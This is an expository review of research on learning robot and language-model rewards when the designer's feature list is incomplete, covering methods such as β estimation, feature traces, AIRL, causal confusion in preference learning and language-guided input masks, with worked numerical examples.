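The method adds a number, β, to the exponential model used in maximum entropy IRL. It also works with costs, which the robot tries to keep low, instead of rewards. If a push u changes the arm's planned path to x_u, then

P(u | θ, β) ∝ exp( −β [ θ · Φ(x_u) + λ‖u‖² ] ).

Φ(x_u) contains the feature totals along the new path, θ contains their weights, and λ‖u‖² is the penalty for the person's effort. If β is 0, all pushes are equally likely whatever the weights, so a push gives no information about the weights. If β is large, the person nearly always chooses the best push for their preferences. Standard maximum entropy IRL keeps β fixed, but here the robot estimates it and treats a low value as a sign that its features don't explain the push well.

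Estimating β and the weights together takes too long while the arm is moving. The robot instead computes u\*, the gentlest push that would have changed its features by the same amount, and sets

β̂ = k / ( 2λ (‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²) ),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push. The reasoning is that someone who wanted only that change in the features would not have pushed much harder than necessary.

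In a made-up example, the robot's only feature is height above the table, pushes have two dimensions, and λ is 1.

| What the person wants | Push | ‖u‖² | ‖u\*‖² | β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lower cup | 3 down, 0.5 sideways | 9.25 | 9 | 4 |
| More distance from their body | 0.5 down, 3 sideways | 9.25 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

Both people push equally hard. Almost all of the first person's push goes into lowering the cup, but the second person's push lowers it no more than a much gentler push would have.

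The robot then updates its weights by

θ_new = θ − α p (Φ(x_u) − Φ(x)),

where x is the path before the push, α is the step size and p is the estimated probability that the features explain the push. To relate β̂ to p, the researchers recorded pushes from 12 people whose aims they knew. Suppose that α is 0.1, that the pushes in the table lower the total height by 3 and 0.5, and that p comes out at 0.9 and 0.1. The cost of height rises by 0.27 after the first push and by 0.005 after the second. A learner that trusted every push would raise it by 0.3 and 0.05, so the false lesson is ten times smaller with the new method.

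### Tests with demonstrations and pushes

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to full demonstrations. These leave enough time to estimate β and the weights θ together, so the robot compared 19 weight vectors at nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. Every weight vector had length 1, because only the product of β and θ affects the probabilities.

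Without that restriction, a low β would appear as small weights. In the earlier route example, the weights have a combined length of 4.1 when the learner has both features, but the single weight is only 0.34 when risk is missing. But a driver who chose routes carelessly would also produce small weights. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a person whose behaviour doesn't fit the exponential model.

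Twelve people guided a real robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf, across a laptop, to just above a table. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to high confidence in the correct weights. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their bodies, a distance that no feature measured, the robot's estimate gave all the weights about equal probability, at the lowest values of β.

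From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot became highly confident that the person cared about the laptop. When other people kept the cup away from themselves without avoiding the laptop, the robot's confidence was low. Pooling all 12 lowered the confidence in the laptop explanation but did not remove it. A missing feature can therefore go undetected when a listed feature happens to vary with it.

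Distance from the table was on the list, but the designer had defined it differently from how people understood it. The feature added up the cup's height along the whole path, so the best path lowered the cup to the table at once and kept it there. Most people lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration was often not enough for the robot to infer what they wanted. With all 12 demonstrations, it recovered the correct weights.

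For pushes, β̂ was significantly higher when the list contained the feature the person was trying to correct. Pushes that the list couldn't explain still changed the listed features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would infer preferences the person didn't have.

In the main user study, 12 new participants corrected a robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. Each used both the new method and one that trusted every push. When the robot's list of features lacked the relevant one, the new method kept the path's features significantly closer to those of the desired path. When the list included it, there was no significant difference between the methods. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method. They did not rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted, which is unsurprising because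 ignoring an unexplained push prevents the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't teach it the right one.

Detecting a missing feature also becomes harder as the list of features grows. With enough features, some combination of weights will explain almost any single push, so the robot needs many varied corrections to rule out every wrong explanation.

### Teaching the missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) added a way for the robot to learn features missing from its list. When β̂ falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature using feature traces. To give a trace, the person moves the arm from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, they might start with the robot's hand directly above the laptop and move it outwards until they are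 comfortable with the distance. They repeat this in several directions and from several heights.

A small neural network φ then learns to give higher values to earlier states in each trace. For an earlier state s and a later state s′, the predicted probability that s has the higher value is

P(s above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / ( exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)) ).

If the network gives the two states values of 2 and 1, this probability is 0.73, and training pushes it towards 1 by widening the gap between the values. A trace with 31 states, about the average in the later experiments, gives 465 ordered pairs.

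The ordering alone would allow the feature's value to fall from 10 to 8 along one trace and from 3 to 1 along another. So the training also pushes the starting states of all traces toward one shared value and the final states toward another. If a trace can't begin where the feature is strongest, the person can say roughly how strong it is at the start.

The robot adds the finished feature to its list with a weight of zero. It then uses the earlier push, which it could not explain, to update that weight and replans its path. The traces teach the robot how to measure closeness to the laptop, and the push shows that the person wants less of it.

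### Six features on a real arm

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) tested the method more fully in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*. An expert user taught a real arm six features: distance from the table, whether a cup was upright, closeness to a laptop, closeness to a laptop in a position not used in training, closeness to a person (which counted more in front of them than at their side), and passing over or between two objects.

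The expert recorded 20 traces for each feature, or 40 for the moved laptop and the pair of objects, and the researchers trained networks on samples of these traces. They measured the error at 10,000 positions throughout the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough for the table and the laptop in its usual position. More complex features needed more traces, and with ten the network learned only the general shape of the feature for the pair of objects.

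The designer still had to choose the network's inputs. The researchers cut a full description of the arm and objects from 97 numbers to 36 (27 coordinates and nine numbers for the hand's orientation). The network still picked up accidental correlations between position and orientation, so the researchers trained each feature on only one of the two. Someone could teach the robot to keep a cup upright without writing a formula for "upright", but the result would still depend on whether the network received the hand's orientation.

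### Comparison with deep inverse reinforcement learning

The main comparison was with maximum entropy IRL using a neural-network reward, which must learn from demonstrations both what matters and how much it matters. In three tasks, the robot started with two features and lacked a third. The true reward gave equal weight to the missing feature and one known feature, and no weight to the other known feature. The neural network received the known features and the raw coordinates.

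The reward learned with feature traces was closer to the true reward than the network's for every amount of data tested, up to ten traces compared with ten demonstrations. Its error fell with more traces, while the network's error did not fall consistently with more demonstrations and varied more with the choice of examples. The researchers also planned paths between 100 random pairs of start and end points, and the paths planned with the taught feature earned more true reward.

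The robot then had to learn everything from scratch, with true rewards that depended on one, two or three features. The person taught each feature with up to ten traces and gave one, two or three demonstrations to set the weights. The neural network had up to 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations. When only distance from the table mattered, the network eventually learned a good reward. With two or three features, teaching them separately worked better.

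Bobu and colleagues made sure that the network received more recorded states than their own method, about 1,900 against 1,100 for three features of average lengths. But the 30 traces contain almost 14,000 ordered pairs, so the person told the robot more than the number of states suggests. The true reward was also a weighted sum of exactly the features that the expert taught, which favours a method that assumes this form. Such a sum could not express a preference for staying away from a laptop only when the cup is full.

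### Why separate teaching can need less data

The researchers attribute the result to what each kind of input contains. When a person demonstrates how to move around a laptop, the robot also sees a curved path, a certain height and perhaps an upright cup. Many rewards could therefore explain the demonstration, and a flexible network needs varied examples to rule out the wrong ones. If the robot already has a feature for closeness to the laptop, it only has to estimate a few weights.

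Traces also cover states that good demonstrations avoid. A careful person never carries coffee directly over the laptop, so their demonstrations contain no examples of the worst positions, but a trace can start there. A careful driver's demonstrations have the same gap, because the collision feature is always zero in them. A trace also compares individual states, while a demonstration provides evidence only about the total reward of a whole path.

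These advantages depend on how well the person teaches. In a second study, 12 people with technical backgrounds taught three features, giving ten traces for each. They dragged a simulated arm with a mouse because the pandemic prevented tests on the real one. The features they taught were much closer in accuracy to the expert's than to those of untrained networks. The difference from the expert's was not statistically significant, but a study this small could easily miss a real difference.

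When the robot lacked only one feature, these imperfect features led to better rewards than deep IRL trained on expert demonstrations with the real arm. When it had to combine several of them from scratch, they gave no reliable advantage over deep IRL. Bobu and colleagues attribute this partly to how hard it is to give three-dimensional traces with a mouse. An expert supplied the corrections or demonstrations that set the weights in both cases, so the study did not test whether a novice could teach a complete reward.

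### What the person still has to know

The method assumes that someone who pushes the arm knows what they want to correct. That is often reasonable when the correction concerns a laptop, but a person may feel uneasy about a movement without knowing whether the cause is its speed, height or closeness. The researchers told participants which features to teach, so the study didn't test this assumption. They also note that people may not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort, and may find it cumbersome to teach a rule with a sharp boundary.

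A person who knows the feature can still teach a different one by accident. If every trace begins above the laptop and moves up and to the left, the network might instead learn height, or distance from the right-hand wall. Traces in varied directions make this less likely, but the person has to realise that variety matters. The robot could help by training several networks on the same traces and choosing starting positions where their values for the feature differ.

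The robot has no built-in test for rejecting a badly taught feature. Bobu and colleagues suggest checking whether the expanded feature list explains the person's original push, or showing the person what the robot has learned. The first check would miss a false feature that happened to fit the push. If a feature already on the list happens to fit the push, the robot may never ask for traces of the missing one, as when it mistook avoiding a person's body for avoiding a laptop.

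### Learning features from similarity judgements

People can often judge that two movements are alike without being able to name the features the movements share. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses such judgements to learn all the features at once. A person watches three trajectories and picks the two most similar. If two paths look different but both stay close to the table and far from the laptop, while the third passes over the laptop, the person might pick the first two.

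A neural network converts each trajectory into a short list of numbers, φ. Training makes the lists for the similar pair, A and B, closer to each other than either is to the third trajectory, C. The loss is

max( d(A, B) − d(A, C) + m, 0 ) + max( d(A, B) − d(B, C) + m, 0 ),

where d is the squared distance between two lists and m is a required margin. Suppose that each list has one number, that m is 1, and that the network first gives A, B and C the values 0, 2 and 1. The loss is (4 − 1 + 1) + (4 − 1 + 1) = 8. If training changes the values to 0, 0.5 and 2, both terms become zero.

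The robot then asks which of two trajectories the person prefers and fits a reward to φ. People can share features but have different rewards, so the similarity answers remain useful when the user or task changes.

The researchers tested this on a small grid and on a simulated arm, whose trajectories each contained 2,037 numbers. The simulated person judged similarity using four features that the robot never saw. Rewards built on features learned from these judgements generalised better than rewards built on features learned without human input or from people's preferences on particular tasks. A user study also found a significant but much smaller benefit. People had trouble examining the arm's movements on a screen, and some struggled to weigh one feature against another. If two paths match in height and another two match in distance from the laptop, a person has to judge which feature matters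 more to decide which pair is more similar. The answers may therefore reflect the person's preferences as well as their features.

The person no longer has to identify or isolate each feature, but the learned features are harder to interpret. The loss depends only on the distances between the lists, so rotating all the lists together leaves it unchanged. A single number in φ could therefore mix height with closeness to the laptop, and no one could tell from its weight how much the person cares about either.

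### Questions about features already on the list

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) deals with features that are already on the list but whose weights the robot has learned poorly. The robot requests demonstrations about these features, and a user study compares three ways of asking. The robot either asks without giving a reason, performs the task with its current reward before asking, or names the feature it is uncertain about. The uncertain feature concerns a person in one task and a laptop in the other.

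In the study's third condition, the robot always names the correct feature. This tests only whether an explanation helps people teach, and leaves out the mistakes a real detection method would make.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the detected gaps when the robot asks people to choose between trajectories. The robot first revises its beliefs about the weights to account for the poorly taught features, then directs the person's attention to those features during the comparison. Neither method lets the robot ask about a feature that isn't on its list.

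## Rewards learned from the raw state, without chosen features

A designer who doubts every feature list could instead let a neural network compute the reward from the state. Bobu and colleagues describe a finite list of features as a truncation of the infinite collection of functions needed to express every possible reward, and a large network can approximate far more of that collection. Wulfmeier and colleagues had already used a network, but its inputs were features supplied by a person, and their method had to solve a complete planning problem after every update. Later methods avoid this repeated planning and take the robot's state as input.

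### Guided cost learning

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, applied maximum entropy IRL to a real robot. They learn a cost c instead of a reward, so a trajectory τ has a probability proportional to exp(−c(τ)). Nobody can compute the sum Z over all possible trajectories for a robot arm whose physics the learner doesn't know, so they estimate it from trajectories the robot has actually tried. The network's parameters θ minimise

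L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ c(τᵢ) + log [ (1/M) Σⱼ zⱼ exp(−c(τⱼ)) ].

The first sum runs over N demonstrations and the second over M sampled trajectories. The weight zⱼ is larger for trajectories that the robot's controllers rarely produce, so common ones don't count too heavily.

Reducing L lowers the cost of the demonstrations and raises the cost of the samples, especially those with low cost. If two samples have equal weights and costs of 1 and 3, the exponentials of their negative costs are 0.37 and 0.05, so the second term raises the first sample's cost about seven times as strongly.

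The estimate is poor unless the samples include trajectories with low costs, so the method alternates between two steps. It first improves the robot's controller a little under the current cost and records what the robot does. It then adjusts the network using all the samples so far. It produces both a cost function and a controller.

The features are now inside the network. Two hidden layers turn the input into a list y of 20 or 100 numbers, and the cost is

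c = ‖Ay + b‖² + w_u‖u‖²,

where u holds the motor torques and the designer fixes w_u. The list y does the job of φ, but training determines both y and the weights on it. The whole cost has about 3,000 parameters for a simple navigation task and 16,000 for inserting a peg into a hole.

A few dozen demonstrations can't determine that many parameters, so Finn and co-authors add two penalties. One penalizes a cost that changes at an uneven rate along a trajectory, and the other penalizes a cost that rises during a demonstration, on the assumption that the expert is making steady progress towards a goal. Like hand-designed features, these penalties encode prior knowledge about the task.

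### Plates and almonds

The robot learned two tasks from 25 to 30 human demonstrations each. The first was to place a plate gently in a slot of a dish rack. The robot succeeded every time, while relative entropy IRL, an earlier sampling method with the same kind of network, never did. The researchers also wrote a cost for this task by hand, but the resulting movement was fast and too forceful, and it cracked a plate.

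In the second task, the robot poured almonds from one cup into another. It succeeded 84.7% of the time with the network, compared with 10% for relative entropy IRL. Both methods scored 0% with a simpler cost, in which y is just the input. That cost is a weighted sum of the input variables, their squares and their pairwise products, the same kinds of terms that Baimukashev and colleagues later used as candidate features.

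This is the study's closest comparison with hand-designed features, and it isn't a hard test for the network. The robot has to keep the cup upright until it reaches the target and then tip it, and the simpler cost function had no feature for that rule. The result shows that generic products of the inputs were not enough, but a designer who knew the task might have done better.

The "raw state" also reflected earlier design choices. For the plate, the cost function's input was the position, orientation and velocity of the gripper relative to the target, so someone had already decided that the target mattered. For the almonds, a separately trained network first reduced the camera images to a few visual features, and the cost network had to locate the target cup from those features. Finn and co-authors leave learning directly from pixels to future work because they expect it to overfit.

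The learned cost for pouring also transferred badly. The robot reached the 84.7% success rate by continuing to adjust its cost while it practised with the cup in a new position. When it reused a finished cost to learn the new position, its success rate fell to 34%. The researchers explain that the demonstrations cover only a small part of the possible variation, so the cost is accurate only near them. They suggest that a user can keep the learned policy and discard the cost. That is sensible if the only goal is to pour almonds into a cup, but it gives up the main advantage of learning a reward, which is that it should still apply in new situations.

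### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aimed directly at rewards that transfer. Their method, AIRL, trains a classifier to tell the expert's actions from the learner's, while the learner tries to make its actions look like the expert's. The classifier has a particular form:

D = exp(f) / ( exp(f) + π(a|s) ).

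The classifier estimates the probability that an action came from the expert as D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), where f is a neural network and π(a|s) is the learner's known probability of taking the action. Suppose the expert and the learner visit a state equally often, and the expert takes a certain action there 50% of the time and the learner 20%. The best classifier gives that action a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2), or 71%, which requires exp(f) to be 0.5. The network therefore learns the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities.

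As a reward, f would reproduce the expert's behaviour in training but might be useless elsewhere. If the expert always went left around a wall, f would reward going left, even after someone moved the wall. This is the ambiguity described at the start, where adding γh(s′) − h(s) to a reward leaves the best policy unchanged until the environment changes. Fu and colleagues build that expression into the network:

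f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

After training, g is kept as the reward and h is discarded. Since g depends only on the state, it can't reward turning left itself. g provably equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward also depends only on the state, actions have deterministic outcomes, and the states are sufficiently well connected.

This formula contains no features, but an assumption about what the reward may depend on still strongly shapes the reward that is learned. That assumption can also lower performance. In imitation from 50 demonstrations, with no change of environment, a simulated half-cheetah scored 1,840 with a reward that could depend on the action and 892 with a reward that could not.

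Restricting the reward to depend only on the state helped in transfer environments. In one test, a simulated point had to reach a goal in a maze whose walls had moved since training, and it did so consistently only with the state-only version of AIRL. Fu and colleagues then learned a reward from a four-legged "ant" running forwards and tested it on an ant with two shrunken, disabled front legs. The new ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, a gait it could not have copied from the expert.

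| Source of the disabled ant's behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Policy trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
| State-only reward learned by AIRL | 130.3 |
| State-only reward from an adversarial version of guided cost learning | −43.4 |
| Policy learned by GAIL in training, reused unchanged | −58.8 |

Of the learned sources Fu and colleagues tested, only the AIRL reward got the ant moving, although the ant scored well under half of what it did with the true reward. They did not test hand-made features. In a later comparison by Baimukashev and colleagues, AIRL beat the hand-made feature lists on three of four robots.

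### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

A network that reads the whole state can use any irrelevant part of it as a feature. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied how much harm this does. Their learner receives pairs of trajectories instead of demonstrations. Each pair is labelled with the better trajectory, and the learner fits a neural-network reward to these labels. The formula is the same as for feature traces, with a trajectory's total reward in place of a state's feature value. Standard reinforcement learning then trains a policy on the learned reward.

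The three main tasks were simulated. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In the other two, a robot feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on their arm. The researchers made trajectories of varying quality by mixing random actions into an expert's behaviour, and used the true reward to label pairs of them. The largest data set contained all 52,326 pairs of 324 trajectories. The learner could observe everything that the true reward depended on, and the labels in these tests contained no mistakes.

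| Task | Held-out pairs predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Poor policy training can't explain the failures, because the learned reward was higher for the bad policies than for the good ones. On Reacher, the failing policy scored 45.0 and the successful one scored 3.4.

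The failing Reacher policy folds its arm and spins. Eight of the network's 13 inputs are irrelevant to the true reward: the sines and cosines of the two joint angles, the target's coordinates, and the joint speeds. In the training data, high speeds occurred slightly more often with high rewards, so the network learned a small bonus for speed. This bonus hardly affects predictions about ordinary trajectories, but it grows with speed. Suppose each unit of speed adds 0.01 and the speeds in the data stay below 5. The bonus is then below 0.05 throughout the data, but a policy that spins at 500 collects 5 per step.

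Feeding failed for a different reason. Almost all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front. Let d be the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, negative in front and positive behind. The true reward for position is −|d|, but a reward of d equals it at −0.3, −0.1 and 0. At d = 0.2, behind the mouth, the true reward is −0.2 but the learned reward is +0.2, so the robot learned to move the spoon past the person's mouth and behind their head.

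Removing the irrelevant inputs helped on Reacher, where performance fell almost in proportion to the number left in. It didn't help with feeding, because the spoon's position is relevant and the network had used it wrongly. A designer could have prevented this mistake by supplying the distance |d| as a feature.

More data did not reliably help. Going from 780 to 52,326 comparisons raised the success rate for feeding from 6% to 60%. On Reacher, the success rate rose only from 4% to 10%, and the average true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7. Larger networks did not reliably help either. In one case, a larger network learned a reward that was closer to the true reward on the training data but further from it on the states the resulting policy visited.

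The exception was the half-cheetah task, which has a simpler reward. With at least 7,140 comparisons, the learned reward roughly matched the true one. Tien and colleagues say this is because the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the inputs.

### Missing inputs and a feature added by hand

Tien and colleagues also removed the food from the inputs to the feeding robot's reward. The reward learned with all the inputs led to success 97% of the time, and the one learned without the food led to success 4% of the time. With the second reward, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled what was on it. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, even though it didn't observe the food either. Information about the food was therefore essential for learning the reward even though the robot could do the task without it, so a designer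 can't judge whether a reward's inputs are complete by checking whether a robot can do the task with them.

The itch-scratching task gives the clearest support for hand-made features. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the target, has moved far enough since the last contact, and doesn't press too hard. The network received the positions and forces needed to work out this rule but never learned it, even with more data, a larger network and no irrelevant inputs. When the researchers added one feature recording whether the robot had just scratched successfully, performance rose dramatically. This feature is the sort of conjunction that FIRL looks for, although here a person supplied it.

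### What carries over to demonstrations

The study is about preferences. Preference data are richer than demonstrations in one way, because they can include collisions, which a careful driver would not demonstrate.

The demonstration methods are better protected in another way. Guided cost learning and AIRL keep comparing the learner's current behaviour with the expert's, whereas Tien and colleagues' learner fits its reward once and then optimises it. If the robot starts to move the spoon behind the person's head, that behaviour appears in the learner's samples but not the expert's, so the next update lowers its reward.

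This protection ends when training ends. As with a reward learned from preferences, nothing corrects a finished reward in a new environment when the policy reaches states that the data never covered. The fall from 84.7% to 34% in the pouring task fits this explanation. The effect of hidden inputs also applies here, since it doesn't depend on the kind of data.

The problem can also arise when programs are trained on a correct reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) compares it to what happens in the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always at the right-hand end during training. Programs trained on the game's own reward can learn to run to the right instead of fetching the coin.

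Held-out accuracy is therefore a poor check on a learned reward. In Tien and colleagues' tests with imperfect labels, some rewards with 99.5% accuracy on validation pairs led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. Training a policy on the reward and watching its behaviour is more informative, and the researchers also recommend collecting new comparisons as the policy changes. A more direct remedy is to ask a person which inputs matter.

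### Choosing inputs by language

Saying "stay away from the laptop" is much faster than teaching a robot a feature for it by hand. *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (2024), by Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, uses a language model to choose the robot's inputs based on such a sentence. The method first describes the scene as a list of objects and their properties. GPT-4 then classifies each type of object or colour, one at a time, as relevant to the task or not. For "something that holds water", the relevant objects might be a pan, a bowl and a container. An image editor blanks out everything else, and the robot learns from the edited images.

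This method copies the expert's actions and doesn't learn a reward, but it makes the same choice a designer makes when writing a feature list. The simulated scenes used 29 kinds of object and 81 colours and textures. The language model's choices were similar to those of human designers and took a fraction of the time. In one version, a person reviews the model's choices and can add or remove items. The simulator gave the robot the exact pixels belonging to each object. A real robot would need a vision system for that, though *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024), which builds on the method, describes object types and colours as reasonably easy to extract with current systems.

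*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to rewards. A robot arm carries a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a person. The state has 19 numbers: three for the position of the robot's hand, nine for its orientation, and seven for the positions of the person, the laptop and the table. For each demonstration and its instruction, GPT-4o produces a mask that marks every number as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). For "stay away from the laptop", the correct mask keeps only the positions of the hand and the laptop.

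The obvious way to use the mask is to set the irrelevant numbers to zero. Hwang and colleagues instead leave them in and penalise the network for responding to them. They add random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and measure how much the reward changes:

L_mask = Σ_s Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · | r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s) |.

Here mⱼ is the mask for the jth number in the state, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state with noise added to that number. If changing the table's height alters the reward by 0.3 when only the laptop matters, the penalty grows by 0.3. Training minimises the usual maximum entropy loss plus a multiple of this penalty, so strong evidence in the demonstrations can still outweigh a wrong mask.

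The network also takes the instruction as an input, so one reward model can represent many preferences. The simulated users liked, disliked or ignored each of five features, such as distance from the laptop and the angle of the mug, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences. The model first trained on 40 of them and then adapted to 30 new ones. It generalised well from as few as five demonstrations per preference. A model that received the instruction but no mask needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform as well.

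### When the language model picks the wrong inputs

Setting inputs to zero worked well with perfect masks. It did poorly with GPT-4o's masks, and the results got worse with more demonstrations, since more data can't restore an input that the mask has deleted. The penalty method still performed better than the model without masks.

Hwang and colleagues measured the masks' accuracy on six simple preferences, each about one object. Precision is the share of inputs the language model marked as relevant that were in fact relevant, and recall is the share of relevant inputs that it marked.

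| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear ("stay away from the laptop") | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Ambiguous ("stay away") | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Ambiguous, then clarified by a language model | 0.71 | 0.88 |

With clear instructions, GPT-4o kept every relevant input and erred only by keeping some irrelevant ones. That is the safer error, because the network can still learn from the demonstrations to ignore them. The results for these six preferences therefore can't explain why deleting inputs performed so badly. That result came from tests where up to five features mattered at once, and the language model presumably missed some of them.

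GPT-5 clarifies an ambiguous instruction by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and guessing what the person was avoiding or approaching. Its guesses included the right answer 76.4% of the time. Recall fell slightly after clarification, probably because a confident wrong guess, such as the table instead of the laptop, excludes the input that matters.

The researchers then recorded 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot arm, covering 50 preferences. They used each learned reward to pick a path for a new preference and measured how much less true reward it earned than the best possible path. This loss was 44.8% smaller with GPT-4o's masks than without masks, and 59.4% smaller with perfect masks.

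However, each reward was used only to choose among recorded test paths, so it was never tested with the freedom that let Tien and colleagues' robots discover fast spinning or the space behind a person's head. The main measure in simulation was the share of trajectory pairs that a reward ranks correctly, a kind of score that had looked excellent for those robots. The masks should help with a problem like Reacher's, which was caused by irrelevant inputs, but they would not stop a network from misusing a relevant input, as in the feeding task. The masks also can't select anything outside the 19 numbers. These don't include the arm's speed, so the language model would have nothing suitable to mark if a person said "move more slowly near me."

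### A weighted sum of learned features

A reward can still be a weighted sum of features when the features are not chosen by hand. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) learned additional nonlinear features along with the weights of a linear reward, and *Asking Smarter Questions* also keeps the linear form. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) use a linear reward to adapt a language model's reward to individual users.

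Developers commonly train language models on a reward learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. They usually fit one reward to everybody, which works badly when people disagree. Barreto and colleagues give each user h their own weights on a shared list of features:

r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y),

where x is the prompt and y is the answer. Suppose the features measure length and formality, and the first of two answers scores higher by 2 and 1. A user with weights of 1 and −1 gives it 1 more unit of reward and prefers it with a probability of 73%. A user with weights of −1 and 1 prefers it with a probability of 27%. A single reward fitted to both would predict 50% and learn nothing about either feature.

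Barreto and colleagues learned the features from people's judgements of answers. They modified a small language model, Gemma 1.1 2B, to produce several outputs instead of one, and trained these outputs as features together with a weight vector for each person who had judged the answers. The only extra information this needs is an anonymous label showing who made each judgement. For a new user, they freeze the features and fit only the weights by logistic regression, a convex problem that needs little data.

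The feature list now depends on whose judgements went into it. With m people making n comparisons each, and a probability of at least 1 − δ, the gap between a fixed model's error on the data and its error on the whole population is at most about

√( (2 ln(2/δ) / m) · (A/n + B) )

when m is large. A measures how much the model's error varies between one person's comparisons, and B how much its average varies between people. More comparisons from the same people shrink the first term but leave the second unchanged. For a fixed total of mn comparisons, the bound is smallest when every comparison comes from a newly sampled person.

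In the main test, simulated users liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length or number of adverbs. The model was not given these properties. After ten comparisons from each of 500 new users, it predicted their other choices correctly about 70% of the time. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model to each user did no better than leaving it unchanged, probably because, as in the example above, a reward fitted to everyone gains little accuracy from computing a feature that people like and dislike about equally. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two large language models from 2024, did no better than chance when given the same ten comparisons. Newer models may do better.

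The researchers also used the reward to choose the best of up to 40 answers written by other language models. It chose better answers than the single shared reward did, and its lead grew with the number of answers. This is mildly reassuring about how the reward holds up under optimisation, since the answers came from outside the training data, but picking from 40 answers optimises against the reward much less than training a policy for a million steps does.

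The simulated users suited the method because their preferences were weighted sums of a few properties. For a more realistic test, Barreto and colleagues replaced them with existing reward models, each trained on many people's judgements. With 50 comparisons from each reward model, their method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. They did not test it on individual people.

The learned features have no names and, as with SIRL, the data don't determine them uniquely. This makes a user's weights hard to interpret, although Barreto and colleagues expect the linear form to make the features' contributions easier to understand. They also note that a designer can easily add hand-made features to the learned ones for properties people have already agreed to measure, such as safety and factual accuracy.
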